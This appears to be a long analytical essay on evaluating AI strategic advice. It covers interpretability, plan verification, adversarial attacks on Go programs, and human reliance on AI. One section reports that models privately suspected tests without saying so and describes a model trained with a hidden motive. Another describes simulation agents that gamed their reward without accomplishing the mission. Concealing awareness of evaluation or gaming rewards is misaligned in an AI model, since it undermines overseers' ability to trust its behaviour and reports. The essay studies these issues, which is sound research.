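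Users can test a model's stated reason without seeing inside the model. If it recommends waiting and its stated reason is that the enemy is short of fuel, users can remove the shortage from the briefing and ask again several times. If the model still recommends waiting just as often, the shortage probably did not drive the advice. This tests only one suspected cause at a time, and somebody has to think of that cause first.

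Newer models may write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring the model than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Reasoning text can also be hard to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model whose reasoning developed through rewards for correct answers, mixed languages within a single line of thought. For the released model, its developers added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance. In tests the same year, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 sometimes used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that their ordinary meanings don't explain. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning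 readable, but adding a reward for readability could make its explanations tidier without making them more accurate.

### Translating internal activity into text

A newer method reads the model's activity instead of its account of itself. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how it works. The activity consists of lists of numbers called activations, and the method uses three copies of the same language model:

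1. The original model processes some text, and researchers record an activation.
2. A second copy turns the activation into a passage of ordinary language.
3. A third copy receives only that passage and tries to reconstruct the activation.
4. Training rewards both new copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

If the passage leaves out something important, the third copy can't recover it, so training pushes the second copy to include whatever the activation contains. For instance, when Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the passage showed that Claude had planned to end the line with "rabbit" before getting there.

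This logic has a gap, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Nothing in the training directly rewards explanations that people can understand or that are faithful to the model, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that reads like English but means something else. However, they found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three models they tested. They also checked their main findings by other methods.

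The method has revealed thoughts that models did not write down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, the explanations showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary use. In a wargame, a model that suspects the crisis is invented may behave differently than it would in a real one, and its notes may not mention the suspicion.

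Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe. AI agents then tried to discover the motive without seeing the training data that produced it. They succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method, compared with under 3% with other tools.

The explanations sometimes contain false details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Readers can catch such errors by checking the original, but errors about the model's reasons are much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many explanations rather than relying on single statements. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to explain. At 300 tokens each, explaining one activation for every token of a 5,000-token plan would take 1.5 million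 tokens.

### How far a complete account has got

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they work together to produce everything it does. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted from this to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating the network's activity into text was proving manageable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, although the team does not yet trust them as the main line of defence.

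*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that researchers had hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but soon learned that networks didn't seem to work like that. Concepts appeared to correspond to combinations of neurons, so that neurons 1 and 2 together might mean a cat, and neurons 1 and 3 a chair. A network of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 possible pairs, and far more combinations of three or more, which helps explain why networks are hard to interpret.

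From 2023, researchers trained separate networks, called sparse autoencoders, to sort out the combinations. These gave clear results on a tiny model but disappointing ones on real models. Different teams analysed the same model and got different results. A combination labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no visible connection to religion. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods.

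Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). By December, DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata dissents, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence. Neurons in the last layer of one much-studied image network looked like jumbles of unrelated things because of faults in the network's design. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive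 and negative activity are counted separately.

Some researchers called the essay a historic breakthrough, while others called it merely good. *I Can See Everything*, which collects the reactions, judges it an important advance but finds no sign that interpretability is close to solved. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the figure for Qwen comes from preliminary checks.

Even if the estimate is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain why a model chose a plan. Researchers would also have to follow how thousands of neurons acted together over a long stretch of reasoning. Anthropic said in 2025 that its tracing method would need improvement before it could handle reasoning thousands of words long.

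### Is some machine knowledge beyond human grasp?

Schut and colleagues concluded in their 2023 preprint that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The abstract of the 2025 version more cautiously places the concepts "at the frontier of human understanding". The caution is justified because the method was likely to find only learnable ideas. It kept concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, and would have discarded a useful idea that was too intricate to teach. Many of the discarded candidates, however, were already familiar or fitted only one position, so they don't amount to a body of unlearnable knowledge.

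The opposite claim, that people could never learn some machine knowledge, concerns essential opacity in Humphreys's sense. The grandmasters did worse on two concepts after studying them, but this is weak evidence for the claim because they had only four examples of each, limited time and no way to ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, which might well have helped.

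Some chess endings are better candidates for knowledge beyond human grasp. Computers have built tables that give the perfect move in every position with seven pieces or fewer, including some forced wins that take more than 500 moves. People understand how the tables were built and can look up any position in them. But nobody has found principles that a person could learn and use to play the longest wins without the tables. If no such principles exist, this knowledge is beyond human grasp because the tables are too large to memorize.

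The same idea suggests how to test whether experts can learn a strategic concept and, if they can't, why. Researchers would first confirm that the concept is real by showing that other machines play better after learning it. They would then give many experts months to study it, with good teachers and free access to the system, and check that the same experts could master difficult but known ideas under the same conditions. If the experts still failed to learn the concept, the researchers could try to compress it into a very small network. If that worked, it would suggest that the teaching was at fault. If it didn't, it would suggest that the concept has no short form, which would explain why nobody could learn it.

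Nobody has published a test like this, and most existing evidence suggests the opposite. AlphaZero shares many concepts with human players, and Go professionals have learned a good deal from programs since 2016. Because language models are trained on human writing, they probably share more of our concepts than AlphaZero does.

People who take strategic advice from a language model are therefore more likely to run out of time to understand an idea than to encounter one that no human could learn. Grandmasters could spend hours studying a dozen puzzles with AlphaZero's answers, whereas a crisis team may have twenty minutes to understand a plan and no answers to compare it with.

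## Checking a strategy nobody fully understands

A crisis team with twenty minutes and a strange plan doesn't have to understand the plan if it can check it. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes about two dozen trial divisions, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is also easy to check, though it eluded mathematicians for decades.

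Claims about strategies are usually hard to check. Checking a multiplication involves a single case, but checking that "this plan works whatever the rival does" involves every possible reply. If the rival has ten options on each turn, a five-turn plan has to survive 100,000 sequences of replies, and a twenty-turn plan 10²⁰. A single sequence that defeats the plan refutes the claim and may be quick to check once somebody has found it, but showing that no such sequence exists can be harder than writing the plan.

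The table ranks the main ways of checking by how much a good result guarantees.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Assumptions that don't fit the world |
| Counterexample checked by calculation | One particular claim is false | Any other error |
| Simulation | The plan did well under the simulator's rules | Wrong rules, and replies that nobody included |
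| Search for a winning reply | This search failed to beat the plan | Replies that a different search would find |
| Track record | The adviser did well on past cases | New kinds of case, and rivals who have studied the record |
| Criticism by a second AI | The critic found no serious objection | Blind spots that both systems share |

Bad results follow a different order. One winning reply outweighs any number of successful simulations.

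### Proof and calculation

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean version, so mathematicians could trust the result before they understood the argument.

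People still have to read the statement and its definitions to make sure the computer has proved what they meant. For a strategy, writing the right statement is the hard part, because a proof covers only the moves and payoffs that somebody wrote down. A proof that a blockade will hold can be valid but leave out supply by air, and aircraft could then break the blockade. Formal proof is better suited to the parts of a plan with settled rules. It can be used to check, for example, whether two units ever need the same bridge at the same hour.

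A calculation can refute a plan with much less work. If a plan needs a convoy to cover 600 nautical miles in a day and the slowest ship makes 20 knots, the convoy can cover only 480. If the ship were fast enough, the calculation would rule out only that one mistake, and the rest of the plan would still be unchecked.

### Simulators and their assumptions

Simulation tests a whole plan, but only under the assumptions of the simulator's designers. In a cyber-defence contest called CAGE Challenge 2, teams trained agents to protect a simulated computer network. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines two of the best agents. The contest's three attackers all followed fixed scripts, and one did nothing.

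The winning agent spent about 56% of its actions trying to remove the intruder from a machine. Fewer than one in 200 of these attempts (0.26% of all its actions) targeted a machine where removal could work. The simulator didn't penalise useless removals. A human attacker might well have noticed the wasted turns and exploited them.

A simulator's scoring can also mislead users of the US Army's AGAMOTTO prototype. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a system for junior leaders who have a few hours to plan and no large staff. It copies the situation from the army's mapping software into a combat simulator, where the leader can watch the plan play out or learning agents can look for a better one. DARPA's SCEPTER programme sends its best plans on to more detailed simulators and human reviewers, but a squad leader using AGAMOTTO would have only this one simulation and their own judgement.

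Corbett checks whether the prototype's simulator reproduces the situation on the map, whether training finishes within six hours on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, and whether the agents accomplish the mission. A later study will test whether the system saves leaders time and effort. In the test mission, a squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad in a copy of a California training village.

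The simulator moved a squad along its planned route. Early attempts at training the agents took more than eight hours, but each of the five training versions Corbett later compared finished within four hours. None of the five met Corbett's standard for a successful attack.

| Version of the training | Average reward | Enemies killed per run | Own soldiers lost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
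| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller learning steps | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward or penalty for single deaths | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three versions with the highest rewards never killed an enemy. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a mediocre strategy, and the reward values suggest it was to approach the enemy without fighting. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points and each kill earned 0.45, so a complete victory over ten soldiers earned about 9.5. But each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002, and a run could last 5,000 steps, so a squad that kept advancing could earn up to about 10 points without firing a shot.

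Anyone who looked only at the rewards would have concluded training was going well. The simulator also left out things real squads do, such as scouting ahead, taking cover in buildings or calling for artillery. Corbett now proposes to start the agents from the leader's own plan. This may speed up training, but it would probably also keep the agents close to what the leader has already thought of.

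### Exploitability

Go has no such gaps between simulator and reality, because the program trains on the real game. A Go program can still fail against an opponent unlike any it faced in training. Exploitability measures this risk. It is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against a given strategy than it would if both sides played perfectly.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent's average gain per round is then:

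- with rock, 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- with paper, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25
- with scissors, 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25

Perfect play by both sides gives an average score of 0, so this player's exploitability is 0.25 a round. Against someone who always plays paper, the player would lose about 25 points over a hundred rounds. Only a player who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

The same player wins 0.25 a round on average against people who always choose scissors. In a club where everyone did this, the player would build up an excellent record and keep it until an opponent started playing paper.

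In small games, a computer can find the best reply to a strategy and calculate the strategy's exploitability exactly. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can do this for a Go program. Researchers can instead train an attacker against the program. The attacker's gain is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since a better attacker might gain more.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

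*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports the best-known search of this kind. The researchers trained an attacking program only on games against KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run the network on any position but could not look at its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which let the game end while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. *Human games*, a collection of the project's games, includes two in which one of the researchers beat this attacker by more than 250 points on a 361-point board.

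The team then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A second attacker, trained against the corrected program, learned to capture a ring of KataGo's stones. This attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 steps a move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. At ten million steps a move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

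If the two sides take each colour equally often, a perfect player would win at least half its games. The attacker won 97.3% of its games, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

KataGo's win estimates would not have exposed the problem, because for most of a losing game they stayed above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but even human amateurs beat the attacker, so the results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors.

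The Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people used the method against several more leading programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it every day, but nobody seems to have exploited either weakness before.

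### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions containing such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against them.

The second defence was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was to use a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer suspected that the original design evaluated groups of stones too locally.

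| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps a move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | The ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | An attacker that skipped those rounds | 512 | 81% |
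| Nine rounds of training | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network | A ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the 4% shows, and defending against any one known attack was easy. But all three defences failed against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to avoid in all its forms. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

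They tested no version later than May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on a newer one. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026)). Shin had said beforehand that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*), and afterwards he was not confident he could repeat the result. The accounts describe him protecting territory and avoiding fights, not using the ring trick.

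KataGo won the first game after opening with a move that people rarely play. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. A move that is slightly worse on the board can therefore still be a good choice against a well-prepared opponent.

### What average strength leaves open

The best player in the world needed a two-stone handicap against KataGo, while a much weaker player who knew the trick could give an earlier version a nine-stone handicap and still win. A program's average strength shows how it does against opponents like those it has already played. If one ordinary game in 10,000 led to a ring and KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by no more than 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent who knows about the ring can aim for it in every game.

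Winning nearly always doesn't show that an AI's strategy is sound if a rival can choose its replies to exploit that strategy. A strong record is more reliable evidence when there is no opponent, as in flood planning, because a storm's path doesn't depend on which wall is weakest.

The Go result may not carry over unchanged to other fields. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* acknowledges that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and other training methods, such as those behind the strongest poker programs, may leave fewer weaknesses. The attackers also had their own copy of KataGo to practise on, which a military rival usually would not. But people used the same trick to beat programs that the attackers had never practised on. A government that takes advice from a commercial language model should also assume that its rivals can ask it the same questions.

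Failing to find a winning reply to a strategy is only weak evidence that the strategy is sound, unless the search was broad. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 versions of one attack method, each trained with different settings. It found little overlap between the strongest 5% of attackers for each agent. An attack that works well on one system may fail on another, so testers have to tune their attacks to the system they are testing.

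Searching for a particular kind of failure also helps. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), the attacker always makes legal moves and chooses those most likely to draw an illegal move from the model. This tests whether the model has learned the game's rules or only what moves usually look like. A planner could similarly look for the believable enemy action most likely to lead the adviser to recommend something impossible.

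### Track records

Strategic decisions rarely produce enough results to build a track record. It takes about 190 independent cases to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time, using a test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A government that faced one serious crisis a year would need nearly two centuries to see that many. Some results also arrive years later, after other events have influenced them, and no two crises are alike.

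*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided the wait by using Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. The study used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after every model's training data ended, so no model could have known the results. Each model predicted which of two projects would raise more, making 870 comparisons that covered every pair in both orders. The human forecasters were 346 managers, who compared pairs using the same information, and three investors with MBAs, who ranked all 30 projects under supervision.

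The researchers then compared the predicted rankings with the money each project raised. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The human forecasts scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster. Combining several models, or models and people, did no better than the best model alone. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

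This is good evidence that models can predict some business results better than managers can. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the 870 comparisons are based on the results of only 30 projects. By a standard approximation, a score of 0.74 from 30 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87. The forecasters also faced no opponent. They judged plans that other people had written, and nobody changed a campaign in response to a forecast.

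*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, in the journal Strategy Science, instead benchmarks AI in strategy simulations. A simulation can make a model face the consequences of its earlier decisions, and researchers can repeat it as often as they like. Csaszar and colleagues object that simulations have known payoffs, so they do not test foresight about outcomes that are really uncertain. Simulated results also depend on the designers' assumptions. The Kickstarter test uses real results, but it does not have the model make any decisions.

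A benchmark of either kind may also penalise original ideas. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate in the same journal, the management scholar Teppo Felin imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633. Its output would contradict Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because nearly all its training text did. Felin concludes that AI can't do strategy, because strategy depends on theories about futures unlike the past. Csaszar replies that people also learn only from past experience.

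Felin mentions models trained only on texts from before fixed dates, ranging from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could ask such a model for advice on a decision from just after its cut-off date and compare the advice with what happened, instead of waiting decades for results. They would still not know what would have happened if people had followed different advice.

### Where organisations will trust AI first

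If organisations hand over decisions only when they can check the results, AI will not take over the easiest strategic decisions first, or the ones it reasons about best. Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger argue in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, an essay with the same title as the debate, that AI will enter strategy "where its performance is most measurable". They name four conditions for handing over a decision:

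1. The organisation can score results credibly and often.
2. It can limit or reverse the damage from a mistake.
3. It can state what a good result is.
4. It can say who is responsible.

Adjusting prices in response to a competitor can meet all four. A company sees sales within days, can set limits on the price and can change it back. A merger meets few of them. The essay compares this with financial trading, where firms quickly gave decisions to machines once they had figures showing that the machines did better. By this argument, an AI system wouldn't need to reason like a person, or even explain itself, as long as its results were good enough.

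The argument is a prediction that fits decisions better than advice. People already ask language models questions whose answers nobody can score, including military ones, because asking takes little effort and a person still makes the final choice. The essay accounts for this by treating advice as a lower level of delegation. But if people nearly always accept an adviser's suggestions, the adviser is in practice making many of the decisions without having met any of the four conditions.

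Measurement is risky, as the essay also recognises, because once a measure becomes a target, people and machines find ways to raise it without achieving its purpose. AGAMOTTO's agents did this within hours. An organisation that delegates whatever it can score will also tend to favour strategies whose results are easy to score, such as cutting prices rather than slowly winning customers' trust.

### A second AI as critic

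When a plan has no proof, no good simulator and no track record, people can still ask another AI system to criticise it. In the debate, Csaszar suggests having one system propose a plan, a second argue against it, a third play the competitors and a fourth play the customers, and then repeating the process. Csaszar expects this to beat a single answer from one model, but offers that expectation as a proposition to test.

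A critic's approval is worth less if the critic makes the same mistakes as the planner. In an invented example, 30% of plans have a fatal flaw, and a critic catches 70% of these but wrongly rejects 20% of the sound plans. About 14% of the plans it approves are still fatally flawed. If the critic misses half of the flaws it would otherwise catch because it shares the planner's blind spots, about 26% of approved plans are fatally flawed, which is only slightly better than the 30% with no critic.

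Several leading Go programs, built by different teams, shared a blind spot and lost to the same ring attack. If one of them had reviewed another's moves, it would probably have confidently approved them. The attacker that found the weakness was a much worse player than any of them, but it was rewarded in training only for beating KataGo. This suggests telling a critic to take the rival's side and try to defeat the plan, instead of asking it whether the plan is good.

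A critic that does this produces claims that people can check by stronger methods. If its objection is that the rival could bring supplies in by air, planners can count the aircraft and calculate how much they can carry, even if they don't trust the critic or understand how it found the idea.

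## Unfamiliar advice and when to rely on it

Checks rarely settle everything about a plan, so people eventually have to decide whether to act on advice that contradicts their own judgement. Such advice may be opaque, and it may also be unfamiliar, meaning far from anything its users know. A navigation app that recommends a driver's usual route home is opaque but familiar. A general may understand every step of an argument for abandoning a strong position and still have no experience of fighting that way. An explanation can make advice less opaque, but people usually need practice to become familiar with it.

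When advice is unfamiliar and its reasoning is hidden, people tend to supply a reason of their own. Late in the first game of the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue made a rook move that did nothing to help its losing position, and its operators resigned one move later. Kasparov's team reportedly worked out that the more natural move also lost, about twenty moves later, and concluded that the machine had calculated that far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program pick a move at random. The move's strangeness was not evidence of deep calculation. In the second game, Kasparov resigned a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn, though we can't know whether his team's misreading of the rook move contributed to this.

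### When other people have to carry out the plan

A stronger plan can be the worse choice if people don't know how to carry it out. Suppose a strange plan succeeds 90% of the time when people execute it correctly and 30% of the time when they don't. For a familiar plan, the figures are 75% and 50%. If people execute the strange plan correctly half the time and the familiar one nine times in ten, the strange plan succeeds 60% of the time and the familiar one 72.5%. Rehearsal could make the strange plan the better choice if it led people to execute that plan correctly more than about 71% of the time.

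Chess players who copy a move that an engine recommends often can't find the moves that should follow it. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess programs to be good partners for weak players. The weak player was a version of Maia, a program that imitates human play, and was trained on games by players in roughly the bottom fifth of an online chess site. In one version of the game, a coin flip before each move decided whether the strong or the weak partner would play it. In another, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak partner chose the move. The opposing team paired the same weak player with Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

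One of the new programs looked a short way ahead and averaged over who might move next. It won 14% of the points against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team won 66% in the coin-flip game. Another searched ahead using only the weak player's judgement. It won 0.5% of the points against Leela in ordinary chess and 60% when it named the pieces.

A worse player can be a better partner. In the coin-flip game, each of the look-ahead program's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But the look-ahead program's weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21. This difference arose partly because the look-ahead program helped its own partner and partly because it set problems for Leela's partner. The program also had an exact model of its partner, which nobody has of a real staff.

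In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and nobody can win without some cooperation. In the version that researchers used, players can't talk, so they can signal cooperation only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, one DORA playing against six programs trained on human play did no better than average, and one human-trained program playing against six DORAs lost badly. The two kinds of program had apparently learned different conventions for cooperating, much as countries drive on different sides of the road.

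The remedy was to make the program care about how people play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) had each simulated player maximise

payoff − λ · D(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is a policy trained to imitate people, and λ sets the price of departing from human play. The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/τ) over the actions the player takes. For a player that always makes the same move, D is simply that move's surprise.

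If the payoffs are fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ · exp(Q/λ), where τ is the probability that people choose the action and Q is its payoff. Suppose people choose a familiar move 99% of the time and an unfamiliar one 1% of the time, and the unfamiliar move's payoff is 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The player then chooses the unfamiliar move 1.6% of the time when λ is 0.1, 60% of the time when λ is 0.01, and almost always when λ is 0.001.

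When planning, the resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumed that players had values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so that some were much more human-like than others. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with λ at 0.0001, which tied it only loosely to human habits. It could therefore play an unusual move when it expected that move to work better, but it based that expectation on the other players responding roughly as people do.

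Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. An average player would score 14.3%, one-seventh of the total. The better version of Diplodocus scored 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games, while DORA scored 13% and came 32nd. The standard errors of three to four points are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between the two programs is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test among programs, an agent that started self-play from a network trained on human games scored only 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

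A strategist may also have to persuade people before they do anything at all. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models an adviser with no power to give orders. If s is the chance that the strategist's choice is right, m the chance that the manager's own choice is right, and ρ the chance that the manager follows the advice, then

chance of a right decision = ρ · s + (1 − ρ) · m

Suppose managers are right 60% of the time on their own. An AI strategist that is right 80% of the time but persuades them only 30% of the time leads to right decisions 66% of the time. A human strategist who is right 70% of the time and persuades them 80% of the time does better, at 68%. This calculation assumes that managers are as likely to follow bad advice as good. If they could tell the two apart, their resistance would be valuable.

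### How people respond when the machine disagrees

People sometimes rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, which researchers call automation bias, and sometimes reject its advice without justification, which they call algorithm aversion. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile systems killed three people after an automated aid made an error and crews followed a practice of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

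*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest experiment on reliance on AI advice in a military setting. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer, usually after seeing a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst that was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology.

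But switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to want help. More worryingly, they responded little to information about the adviser's quality. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised switching by only about 2 percentage points.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% versus 4.6%), while the public made almost no distinction. Military training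 may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and were much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The estimate adjusts for these differences, but it can't account for every other way cadets differ from the public.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that aversion was much more common than bias, but this figure is probably misleading. The cadets' 516 trials are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include rounds where the advice confirmed the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer was not a rejection of the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns against inferring reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the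 start.

Cadets are also much less senior than the people who make strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but it examined what makes them trust AI, not what they do when AI contradicts them.

Expertise in a task seems to offer limited protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

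AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice almost eliminated this answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy only partly restored it. In a crisis, "we don't know yet" may be the best answer, because it leads people to wait or gather more information.

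Using a language model does not necessarily improve foresight. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people analysed strategic problems, some of them with a language model. The model led them to consider more aspects of a problem but in less depth, and their foresight did not improve.

### Who is right when they disagree

An adviser's overall accuracy includes the cases in which it agrees with the person it advises, where its advice changes nothing. The value of the advice depends on how often the adviser is right when the two disagree. Suppose a machine and an expert each choose between two options in the same 1,000 cases.

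| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 870 | 80 |
| Machine wrong | 30 | 20 |

Out of 1,000 cases, the machine is right in 950 (95%) and the expert in 900 (90%). They disagree in 110 cases, and the machine is right in 80 of those (73%). When they disagree, the expert should therefore usually defer to the machine, but with about 73% confidence rather than 95%.

For any choice between two options, if a is the machine's accuracy, h the expert's and d the share of cases where they disagree, the machine's accuracy in disagreements is

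½ + (a − h) / 2d

In this example, the machine is right in 0.5 + 0.05 / 0.22 = 0.73 of disagreements. That share depends on how often the machine and the expert disagree, as well as on their accuracies. If the same two disagreed in 6% of cases, the machine would be right in 92% of those. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree in 14% of cases, and the machine would be right in 68% of those.

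Following the machine every time gives 950 right answers, while someone who always knew whether to believe the machine or the expert would get 980. To do better than 950, the expert has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the machine, but they are right in only 27% of all disagreements. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule it. A good reason would be specific to the case, such as a report that reached the expert but not the machine.

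People often fail this test. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein et al., 2026) cites a finding from 106 experiments that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

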